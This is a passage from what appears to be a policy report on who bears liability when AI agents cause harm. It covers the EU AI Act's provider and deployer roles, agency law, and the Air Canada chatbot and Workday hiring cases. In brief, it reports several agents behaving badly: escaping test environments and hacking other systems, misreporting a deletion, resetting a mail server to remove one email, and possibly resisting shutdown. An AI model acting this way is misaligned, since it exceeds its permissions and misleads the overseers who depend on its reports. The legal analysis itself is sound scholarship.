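Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that the Act offers a model for AI agents. Its central claim is that as users lose control over what an agent does, liability should move to the companies that built it. It proposes five levels of autonomy, based on who decides when and how the agent acts and how much of the outside world the agent can reach. At levels 1 and 2, liability would stay largely with the user. At level 5, where the agent acts with minimal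 human involvement, developers would bear more of it.

Interface groups the model developer with the companies that build the surrounding software, and would often hold them jointly responsible. The clinic's patients would then not have to find out which company's code misread "free up Friday". An insurer could pay them promptly and recover the money later, as with cars. Interface also predicts that holding the most autonomous agents to a higher standard of care would give developers a reason to build in approval steps and emergency overrides.

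Developers do control things that users can't change, and someone with no practical way to intervene shouldn't be blamed for not intervening. But under the Act, a driving feature is either authorized or not, and either on or off, so the motorist knows who is responsible before letting go of the wheel. Interface instead uses a gradual scale of levels, and even its account of level 3 varies, with liability beginning to shift in one passage and remaining with the user in another. It acknowledges that measuring an agent's autonomy is an open research problem. A court might have to decide an agent's level after the harm, when it is too late for the user to take more care.

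The Act can draw a sharp line partly because driving is a bounded task. Traffic law already defines many of the mistakes, and the UK government says two of its agencies adapted the framework for human driving tests to assess vehicles. The government can also count crashes per mile. It cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, though the London Assembly is not convinced that results from American cities will hold on London's more complex roads. An office agent, by contrast, may answer email, edit a budget and book travel in the same afternoon. No agreed standard of careful and competent work covers that whole job, and good results in one office may be weak evidence of how the agent will perform in another.

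General AI agents also have no equivalent of the Act's authorization. Interface accepts that users therefore have a greater duty to choose an agent carefully, and developers a greater duty to explain what it can safely do. It also warns that if less control always meant less liability, users might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly, thinking they were "off the hook". This is a strong reason not to copy the immunity by itself. A motorist can rely on a regulator's decision that the car is safe without supervision, whereas the clinic has only its supplier's assurances and whatever testing it can do itself.

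The handover is also less clear. A software agent can work in several programs for hours after the person who started it has gone home, without reaching a point where control passes back. Stopping it partway may leave a job half done. But an agent can usually hold 40 cancellations until the morning, while a car on a motorway can't wait long for its owner. Developers could therefore require a handover before any step that is hard to reverse, and give people much longer to respond than a motorist gets. The person would still have to read the request properly instead of approving it out of habit.

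Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles don't cover all the risks from AI that acts in the physical world. Such systems are hard to test by current methods because they are highly autonomous and learn continuously, and many software agents share both features.

Parts of the Act could still be useful without the rest. A public register naming one responsible company for each agent would help an injured person even if nobody had certified the agent as safe. Compulsory insurance would help too, though less than on the roads. A car crash victim knows a car was involved, but Interface points out that people may not realize they have dealt with an AI agent. Some losses, such as a missed job opportunity, are also harder to prove than a broken leg.

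The full scheme, including the user's immunity, seems best suited to agents with narrow jobs. A health regulator could authorize the clinic's agent to move appointments in one calendar, on condition that it pauses before cancelling a sixth appointment. The software firm would answer for mistakes within those limits, and the receptionist would be at fault only if they ignored a clear request to take over. The protection would end if the clinic bypassed those limits to let the agent advise patients on medication. Under the Act, motorists likewise lose their immunity if they tamper with a car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorized to.

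## The EU AI Act's split between provider and deployer

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the best-known example of role-based allocation. It covers many more kinds of software than Britain's Act, but it mostly leaves companies to assess their own products, whereas Britain's Act has a regulator approve each self-driving feature before anyone relies on it.

### Who counts as a provider or deployer

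The EU AI Act gives the provider the most duties. The Act's current text, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, nonprofessional purposes. An agent developer is therefore normally a provider, and a company that builds an agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer. Developers of general-purpose models are also providers, but under separate rules.

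Most of the oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, education and credit assessment. The clinic's scheduling agent probably isn't on that list. If it isn't, the Act's detailed rules on logs, stop buttons and trained overseers wouldn't apply to it, even though a canceled appointment could delay a diagnosis.

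Classifying an agent by its intended use is difficult when it can do almost any office job. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. In May 2026, the European Commission proposed draft guidelines with a stricter test, under which a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

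### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| Rules | Who has the duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices; support for staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | February 2, 2025, with some bans added on December 2, 2026 |
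| Documentation and risk duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | August 2, 2025; the Commission could enforce them a year later |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system | Providers and deployers | August 2, 2026, with a grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring | Mainly providers and deployers | December 2, 2027 |
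| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Mainly providers and deployers | August 2, 2028 |

The postponed rules include Articles 12 (logs), 14 (human oversight), 25 (changes of role) and 26 (deployers' duties). An employer that uses an agent to screen applicants must still obey laws on discrimination and data protection, but the Act doesn't yet require it to appoint a trained overseer.

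A high-risk system already on the market when its rules take effect must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. Suppliers therefore have a reason to release a hiring agent before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning it. Suppliers often replace a system's underlying model, but the Omnibus doesn't specify whether that would be a significant change.

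### A hiring agent, from design to a bad decision

Suppose a software firm sells a supermarket chain an agent in 2028 that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and sends rejections. The agent runs on another company's model. The software firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

Before the sale, the firm must identify foreseeable risks, examine its data for bias, test the agent and write instructions for the chain. It must build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee the agent. It must also sign a written agreement with the model developer on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The firm then assesses whether the agent meets the rules, registers it in an EU database and puts its own name and contact details on the agent or its documentation.

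The chain has fewer duties. Under Article 26, in Osborne Clarke's text, it must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the agent's input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the agent and tell applicants that it is using one. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system, but an ordinary private employer doesn't have to.

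Suppose the agent marks down applicants with long gaps in their work history, and so rejects many people who have been seriously ill. Nobody at the chain notices for two months. The firm should have looked for this bias before selling the agent. To find it afterwards, the chain might need to compare rejections with health data, which EU law protects closely. The Omnibus lets deployers use such data when strictly necessary to detect bias, but expressly doesn't require them to look for it. The chain is well placed to find the pattern, but its only clear duty is to monitor the agent according to the firm's instructions.

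The chain's duties are clearer once it discovers the problem. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend the agent and tell the firm and the regulator. A breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights also counts as a "serious incident", which the chain must report immediately, first to the firm. The firm must investigate with the chain's help and fix, disable or withdraw the agent as appropriate. It must also inform its other customers, who may have been rejecting similar people.

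The investigation will rely on the logs. The firm and the chain must each keep any logs it controls, generally for at least six months. The Act assigns this duty by control as well as by role, which makes sense because a company can't preserve records it doesn't hold. But if the logs are on the model developer's servers, these provisions may not require either the firm or the chain to keep them. The firm should settle this in its agreement with the model developer.

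A rejected applicant can complain to the national regulator and, under Article 86, ask the chain to explain the agent's role in a decision that significantly affected them. But according to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Act does not give individuals a right to sue. An applicant would have to sue under another law, as in the American litigation over Workday's screening software.

### When a customer becomes the provider

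The roles can change after a sale. Under Article 25, a deployer or another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a manager at the supermarket chain tells its general office agent to rank applicants instead of buying the hiring agent. If the office agent wasn't already high-risk, this instruction could make the chain its provider. The chain would then need a risk management system, a formal assessment, and technical documentation that it would have to keep for ten years. The original supplier would no longer be the provider of that system.

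The supplier would have to help by sharing documentation and known ways the agent fails, and by giving the chain access for testing. The European Union's Omnibus spells out this help and adds fines for withholding it. But a supplier owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The chain could then have all the provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out. This exemption is fair to a supplier that warned its customers, and it gives the chain a good reason to buy a proper hiring product. It doesn't help much if the manager had no idea that one instruction could change the company's legal role.

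Under the Act, a modification is "substantial" if the provider's original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. In *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), CERRE, a Brussels think tank with corporate members, introduces two papers on how companies should share responsibility as their systems change. It warns that a routine update or a new dataset might move a system into the high-risk category. The hiring firm can reduce the uncertainty by describing planned changes in its original assessment. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that stores recruiters' corrections and gradually changes how it ranks people, because the firm that built the memory and the chain that filled it both contributed to the change.

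A different test applies to changing a general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says a company can become the provider of a new model if its modification uses a third of the computing power that went into the original. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the company's duties then cover only the modification. Writing instructions for an agent or connecting it to a calendar would not come close to the one-third threshold.

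### The model developer's separate duties

Developers of general-purpose models must give the companies that build on them the information they need to comply with the Act. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to do this. *Regulating AI Agents* counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

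The code requires developers to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must test a model with the tools it might have as part of an agent. But the code has little on how people should oversee an agent once it is working, and no specific requirement for emergency stops.

These rules could easily fail to cover the hiring agent's fault. Unfair treatment of people with gaps in their work history may not count as a systemic risk, particularly if a less advanced model causes it. CERRE (2025) found that developers of models without systemic risk have no comparable duties to monitor their models after release. The Act also does not require these developers and the companies building on their models to share information about serious incidents. If the model causes the unfair rankings, the hiring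 firm might fix its own product while other firms continue to build on the same model.

Companies that supply only an agent's tools, such as a service that extracts details from résumés, are neither model providers nor system providers. The Act relies on their contracts with the system provider to secure information and cooperation, and the Commission may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. *Regulating AI Agents* expresses doubt that the contracts will produce enough of either.

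Enforcement is also split between national regulators, which usually supervise high-risk systems, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and many systems whose developer also made the model. The hiring firm and its model supplier would therefore probably answer to different regulators. The AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025 for all its work, and it paid technical staff well below what the UK's AI Security Institute paid, let alone AI companies.

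### Whether people can follow and halt an agent

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behavior, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and halt it in a safe state.

*Regulating AI Agents* calls some of these assumptions naive. People may not be able to follow an agent that works at superhuman speed or passes tasks to other agents. Someone must anticipate what should trigger an automatic shutdown, and some actions leave no safe state to return to, as when a rejected applicant has since accepted another job.

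This criticism is weaker for the hiring agent than for many other agents, because applicants can wait a day while a recruiter reviews the rejections. Article 14 also requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, which need not mean live supervision of every step. But a recruiter who reviews one application at a time may miss the bias, because each rejection could look reasonable. The recruiter might approve 300 rejections before anyone noticed how many of the applicants had been ill.

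*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures without clearly requiring deployers to use them. This seems slightly overstated, because the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures and Article 26 requires deployers to follow them. If the firm's instructions tell recruiters to review every rejection, the chain has to arrange those reviews. The weakness is that the chain's duty depends on what the firm writes, and a firm that advertises its agent as a way to save labor has little reason to prescribe hours of checking.

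*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, published in June 2026 by the software trade association BSA, defends the division by role. It argues that each company's duties should match what it knows and controls. A model developer knows how it trained the model but not how a supermarket will use it. The supermarket can see the results, receive complaints and include human review. BSA compares this to privacy law, which separates companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it for them. The paper also distinguishes "integrators", who build a model into an application, from the model's developers.

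BSA is right that a model developer would be a poor judge of one shop's applicants. Its members also benefit from limits on their responsibility for what customers do. The paper doesn't discuss agents, and its argument is less convincing when a customer writes an agent's instructions and connects its tools. That customer does some of the integrator's work, probably without the integrator's knowledge. BSA accepts that one company can be both developer and deployer, but the company still has to realize it has taken on a second role.

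Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, address the problem of speed differently, by moving much of the oversight to before the agent starts. They agree that approving every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and that reviewing overall patterns can come too late. Under their proposal, the person in charge would write a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints and values for the agent, with conditions under which it must ask for help. Afterwards, that person would inspect the logs and the agent's reasons, and then revise the agenda.

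Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a research leader's email. It can answer dozens of messages an hour without approval, but it has to protect unpublished work and pass on anything that needs the leader's attention. An experienced human secretary would have learned many of these expectations from colleagues and could be asked whether they understood them. With an agent, Baum and colleagues argue, the leader has to write the expectations down.

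The supermarket's agenda could forbid the agent from penalizing gaps in work history, hold all rejections overnight and require a recruiter's decision on borderline cases. A weekly comparison of rejection rates would reveal some patterns that individual reviews miss. Baum and colleagues think this approach is arguably compatible with Article 14. It also fits BSA's view that the deployer knows the setting best, but the software firm must build logs that the supermarket can read and controls that enforce the rules.

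Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda can create an illusion of control. To help assign responsibility, they distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. If the chain forgot to mention work gaps, it should improve its rules. If the agent ignored a clear rule, the firm has more to explain. They also hold that the person in charge must answer morally for the outcome even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. Answering here means giving an account of what happened, not paying compensation.

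### The research exemption and the planned investigations

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. It separately exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

The exception became important after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Some lawyers argued that the research exemption puts such testing outside the law's scope. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according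 to Reuters.

The companies' best argument is that the exclusion covers internal tests of an unreleased model. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a simulation is operating in the real world, but nobody planned to test it there.

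The Commission could respond that the exclusion ends when a model goes on the market, so it wouldn't cover tests after that point. Some duties also begin before release. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, developers must notify the AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk, and under the Code of Practice they assess whether to continue developing it. It would be strange to require a company to assess the risk of losing control of a model but ignore a test in which that happened. This argument is stronger for models already on the market than for those never released.

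In an internal test, one company may train the model, build the agent and give the instructions, so dividing duties between provider and deployer wouldn't settle this dispute. The company can carry out nearly every oversight task, but it is unclear whether the Act requires it to. Even if the Act's exclusion applies, other EU law still covers the testing.

### What software makers will owe injured people

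The AI Act lets regulators order corrections and impose fines, but it doesn't provide compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, helps some injured people get it. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Its maker is strictly liable, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the maker refuses. It can also presume either one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial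 activity.

Makers also remain responsible for more of what happens after a sale. If a defect came from an update under their control or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update, they can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when it left them. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component, which could include a model developer, can be liable too. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

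If a defect causes the clinic's agent to cancel a patient's appointment and the delay makes an illness worse, the patient could claim against the software firm without having a contract with it or showing which employee made the mistake. The firm could then seek a contribution from the model developer. The patient therefore has less need to know how the companies divided their duties, but could still struggle to prove that the delay worsened the illness.

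The rejected job applicant gets no such help. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability under it, so the applicant would have to rely on employment law, and the supermarket would be the obvious defendant.

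## Agency law and the Air Canada and Workday cases

The EU's new liability rules don't help the rejected job applicant, but an American court is testing the older idea that a company that does part of an employer's hiring may count as the employer's agent. The idea comes from the common law of agency, the mostly judge-made rules that apply when one person acts for another. These rules already help decide who pays when a broker exceeds a client's budget or a delivery driver hits a cyclist.

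The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the rules of agency law in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* in 2006. The Restatement isn't binding, but American courts widely rely on it. Under one of its comments, a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent, and is "at present" an instrument of whoever uses it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and some scholars already want one.

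Putting the clinic's scheduling agent in the receptionist's legal position is only a thought experiment for now. It is useful for finding the rules that a person could satisfy but software can't, because one of the companies has to satisfy those rules instead.

### Consent, control and authority

An agency relationship begins when a principal indicates that someone is to act on its behalf and under its control, and that person agrees. The receptionist agreed by taking the job. Software can't agree to anything, so a company, most plausibly the software firm, would have to agree in its place. The firm would then owe the clinic duties that an ordinary software vendor doesn't.

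The principal must also keep a right of control, which includes the right to give new instructions during the work and to end the relationship. This control is never perfect, because any human agent has to interpret instructions, but the clinic's manager can at least tell the receptionist to stop. To give the manager the same power over software, the firm would have to build a stop control and a way to change the instructions partway through a job.

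Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 to send a document by overnight mail, as long as it arrives by 10 a.m. The agent can choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the postal service has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may owe the principal the extra $50.

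A receptionist whose manager asks for Friday to be freed up must interpret the request as the clinic would want, and sometimes has to ask what the manager meant. The clinic wants its patients seen, so canceling 40 appointments without offering new dates would probably exceed the receptionist's authority. If software did the job, the clinic would have to put such assumptions in writing, and the firm would have to make the agent ask when an instruction was unclear. Software has no money to pay the $50, so the clinic would bear that loss unless its contract made the firm pay.

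Apparent authority protects outsiders by binding the principal when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the principal's own conduct created that belief. Suppose the clinic privately forbids the receptionist to waive cancellation fees, and the receptionist waives one anyway. A patient who doesn't know about the ban can hold the clinic to the waiver, because the clinic put the receptionist at the front desk. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent answered the clinic's phone, the clinic would be bound by the agent's promises, whatever its hidden instructions. To avoid this, the clinic would have to tell patients what the agent can't promise, or get the firm to block such promises. Statutes on electronic contracts may also bind the clinic, even if the AI isn't legally an agent.

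Outsiders also need to know whom they are dealing with. A person who makes a contract without revealing that there is a principal usually becomes a party to it, so the other side can sue that person. It cannot sue an AI agent that conceals its principal. Riedl and Desai therefore want agents that buy and sell to disclose whom they act for, a need they think computer scientists have neglected.

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the clinic learns about the 40 cancellations and gives the empty slots to new patients, a court might treat that as approval. Ratification generally requires knowledge of the important facts, but a court can hold a principal's choice not to learn them against it, so leaving the agent's log unread may not protect the clinic.

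### What a legal agent owes the principal

A legal agent also owes the principal several duties, some of them "fiduciary", meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests first.

| Duty | What a human agent must do | Who would have to do what if software did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit, take no secret profit and protect confidential information | Software firm and model developer: keep their own commercial interests out of the agent's choices, or disclose them and get the clinic's consent |
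| Disclosure | Tell the principal facts that matter to the work | Software firm: report what the agent did and what it is known to do badly |
| Care | Work as competently as similar agents normally do, allowing for any special skill | Software firm: test the agent for the job it is sold to do. Clinic: choose a suitable product |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions | Clinic: give clear instructions. Software firm: enforce the limits. Model developer: train the model to refuse unlawful requests |

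In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that current software fails at all four. On loyalty, they cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when the system's instructions encouraged it. On disclosure, they cite an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from one file, but they were still in the text of the session. Another agent reset a mail server to delete a single email. Agents also miss instructions as the number of conditions grows, and they still comply with some harmful requests.

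Human agents fail too, and agency law doesn't expect perfection from them. Cheong and colleagues' stronger argument is about how to recognize a breach. A court can compare a careless broker with a reasonable one because licensing exams, professional codes and earlier malpractice cases have established what brokers normally do. Benchmarks rank AI models, but they don't establish how many appointments a careful scheduling agent may wrongly cancel. Courts can apply a human agent's duty after the fact, but according to Cheong and colleagues, somebody has to turn that duty into a design specification beforehand when the agent is software.

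Kolt sees a further difficulty with the duty of care. Because special skill raises the standard, an agent built for medical scheduling would have to perform better than a general office agent doing the same job. This seems fair to patients, but it might discourage the richest AI companies from making specialized agents and leave that work to firms with less money for safety.

Contracts can also narrow these duties. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission that makes a very similar case, points out that courts generally accept such terms if the principal consents, and that users of large digital services consent without any real power to bargain. In some fields, the law limits which duties an agent can escape by contract. California, for example, licenses talent agencies and bans them from splitting fees with employers. Most of the work AI agents do, such as managing email,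 has no such rules.

### Subagents and the principal's liability

An agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the clinic's scheduling agent passed the job of contacting patients to another supplier's software, this rule would require the software firm to get the clinic's permission and take responsibility for the other supplier's mistakes. That would help the clinic, which may not know the other supplier exists.

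*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the software itself would make a poor subagent. A subagent must be personally liable to the principal, and software can't pay damages. A subagent must also put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it, but the software supplier's instructions usually override the customer's. The paper concludes that if there has to be a legal agent, it can only be the company that provides the service, which would answer for the software's acts as its own.

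Patients are more interested in whether the clinic would pay. Under the Restatement, a principal answers for a legal agent's wrong in several situations:

- The agent acted within its actual authority, or the principal ratified the act.
- The principal was careless in choosing, training or supervising the agent.
- The agent committed the wrong through statements or dealings that it appeared to have authority for.
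- The agent was an employee acting within the scope of the job. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer".

The second situation concerns the principal's own fault, so it needs little adaptation. A clinic that buys an untested agent and ignores complaints is careless whether or not the agent has legal status. But a carelessness claim requires foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this requirement suits software that behaves unpredictably. One answer would be to ask whether the clinic could have foreseen the general kind of mistake, such as a mass cancellation, even if nobody could have predicted the request that set it off.

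The rule for employees is harder to apply to AI agents. Courts ask whether the employee was doing the employer's work or pursuing some private purpose. In a 1968 case, an American appeals court held the government responsible for a drunken sailor who damaged a dry dock while returning to his ship, because such conduct was a foreseeable risk of running a ship. Software doesn't get drunk or run personal errands, so Cheong and colleagues think the test gives courts little guidance. *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests it would be more natural to treat every deviation as part of the job, which would make the provider fully responsible. That would be close to strict liability, which would be simpler to adopt openly.

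Relying on control can also discourage oversight. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that if a principal's liability depends on how closely it controls an agent, companies could avoid liability by not controlling their AI. CoSAI's scheme has a similar weakness because a clinic that turns off approvals becomes less accountable for what the agent does.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

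In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked into flights on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page explaining that the reduction was not available retroactively. Moffatt didn't open the page. When the airline refused a refund, Moffatt claimed C$880, the difference between the two fares, as reported in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation*.

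*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He rejected the argument, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on an ordinary page or in a chat.

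Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline had carelessly made a false or misleading statement and that they had reasonably relied on it. The airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and it couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

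The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a legal agent. A company is normally responsible for what its help desk staff tell customers, because customers reasonably assume that the staff speak for the company. The tribunal instead treated the chatbot as part of the website, which was simpler and avoided deciding what a chatbot can intend or agree to. California has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

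Moffatt didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot or why its answer was wrong. That helps customers, but the decision gives companies little guidance on oversight. Someone should have checked the chatbot's answers against the airline's policies, and the ruling leaves Air Canada and any supplier to settle who. It is also a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. If the chatbot had issued the refund itself, the airline might have argued that the payment was unauthorized and asked for the money back. A court would then have had to consider what Moffatt could reasonably believe about the chatbot's powers, which is a question of apparent authority.

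### Workday and the employers that use its software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in a federal court in California. He alleges that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

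Mobley first had to show that the law applied to Workday. The federal discrimination statutes he relies on mainly cover employers, and Workday was not his prospective employer. He began by arguing that Workday was an "employment agency", a category for businesses that find workers for employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. His second complaint relied on the statutes' definition of "employer", which includes an employer's agents.

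In July 2024, Lin allowed the case to continue on that basis. She reasoned that employers can't escape the statutes by delegating hiring. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated a traditional part of hiring to its software, which rejected some applicants and recommended others. One rejection had reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had reviewed his application. Lin distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet, which only sorts applicants as the employer directs.

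Lin was also concerned about a gap in the law. Suppose a supplier deliberately designed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers knew nothing about it. The employers would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the law didn't cover the supplier, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. However, she dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination, along with the employment-agency theory. He could still argue "disparate impact", meaning that the tools disproportionately excluded some groups, regardless of intent.

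In May 2025, Lin provisionally let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and didn't receive a recommendation. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to people screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, and ordered Workday to identify the customers using them.

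These orders left it to later stages of the case to decide whether the software discriminates, whether Workday is in fact the employers' agent, and whether anyone is owed compensation. In 2024 the judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. The 2025 certification was preliminary, so Workday could later ask the judge to break up the group.

Neither Rivers nor Lin treated software as the legal agent. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Lin wrote about employers delegating work to Workday's tools, but the possible agent was Workday itself, a company that can be sued and can pay. Her reasoning also differs from ordinary agency law. She asked what work the employers had delegated, whereas a court applying the Restatement strictly would probably have asked whether an employer such as a supermarket can control a ranking system it shares with thousands of other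 Workday customers. A company may therefore be an agent under a discrimination statute without owing its customers the full duty of loyalty.

Moffatt recovered from the deployer, Air Canada, while Mobley is trying to recover from the supplier, Workday. Agency law allows for both, because a legal agent is generally liable for its own wrongs even when the principal is also liable. Employers could still face claims if Mobley succeeds.

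### Why rewards and penalties don't carry over

*Agents Aren't Agents* describes a hypothetical real estate broker whose client wants to hide a crack in a house. The broker refuses, partly out of fear of losing a license or being sued. An AI agent has no license or savings to lose, so it will refuse only if somebody has trained or instructed it to.

Kolt finds much of agency law useful but reaches a similar conclusion. The law and the related economics of delegation identify four problems that AI agents share with human ones: the agent may know things the principal doesn't, may misread incomplete instructions, may serve someone else's interests, and may pass the work on. The usual remedies work less well on AI agents. By default, commissions and fines don't motivate software, and giving an AI agent an interest in its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant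 to prevent. Dismissal is also harder if a business can't run without the agent or the agent resists being shut down.

Many failures also have nothing to do with motives. One of Kolt's examples, a customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation, closely resembles what happened to Moffatt. Air Canada's chatbot had no motive to mislead anyone, and rewarding it would not have made it more accurate. The biased ranking that Mobley alleges could also come from a program that did what its designers asked but had effects they failed to test for.

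Kolt also doubts that people can keep up with AI agents well enough to monitor them, especially when the agents act unexpectedly. Other AI agents could monitor them, but they may share the same weaknesses, and detecting a problem doesn't fix it. The Air Canada case suggests that Kolt is too pessimistic about simple tasks. The chatbot contradicted a page it linked to, and an employee with a list of common questions could have found the error in an afternoon.

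Workday's software is harder to monitor because bias may show up only across many applications, as with the supermarket's hiring agent. An employer that hires 50 people a year may never have enough data to notice it. Workday may be able to compare results across many employers, which would be much harder with thousands of separate human recruiters. Monitoring therefore looks more promising for finding patterns than for checking individual decisions, provided the company with the data has the duty to monitor. Kolt partly agrees, since he wants better records of what agents do and more access for outside auditors.

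Penalties can still influence companies. Kolt would allocate liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Air Canada meets both tests, and Workday probably does too, though its customers may be able to choose the settings. An award of about C$800 is unlikely to change how an airline tests its software, unless many customers with the same complaint also sue. A collective action that could include millions of people gives a supplier a much stronger reason to check its rankings.

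### Building the rules into the software

If software doesn't respond to penalties, its makers could design it to behave as agency law expects. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat the law as a list of "harms to avoid and goals to meet", which engineers can address in their own way. They oppose treating software as a legal agent. In a 2025 draft of the paper, they warn that the more independence people attribute to software, the more its makers will try to limit their liability. Air Canada's defense is a good example of this.

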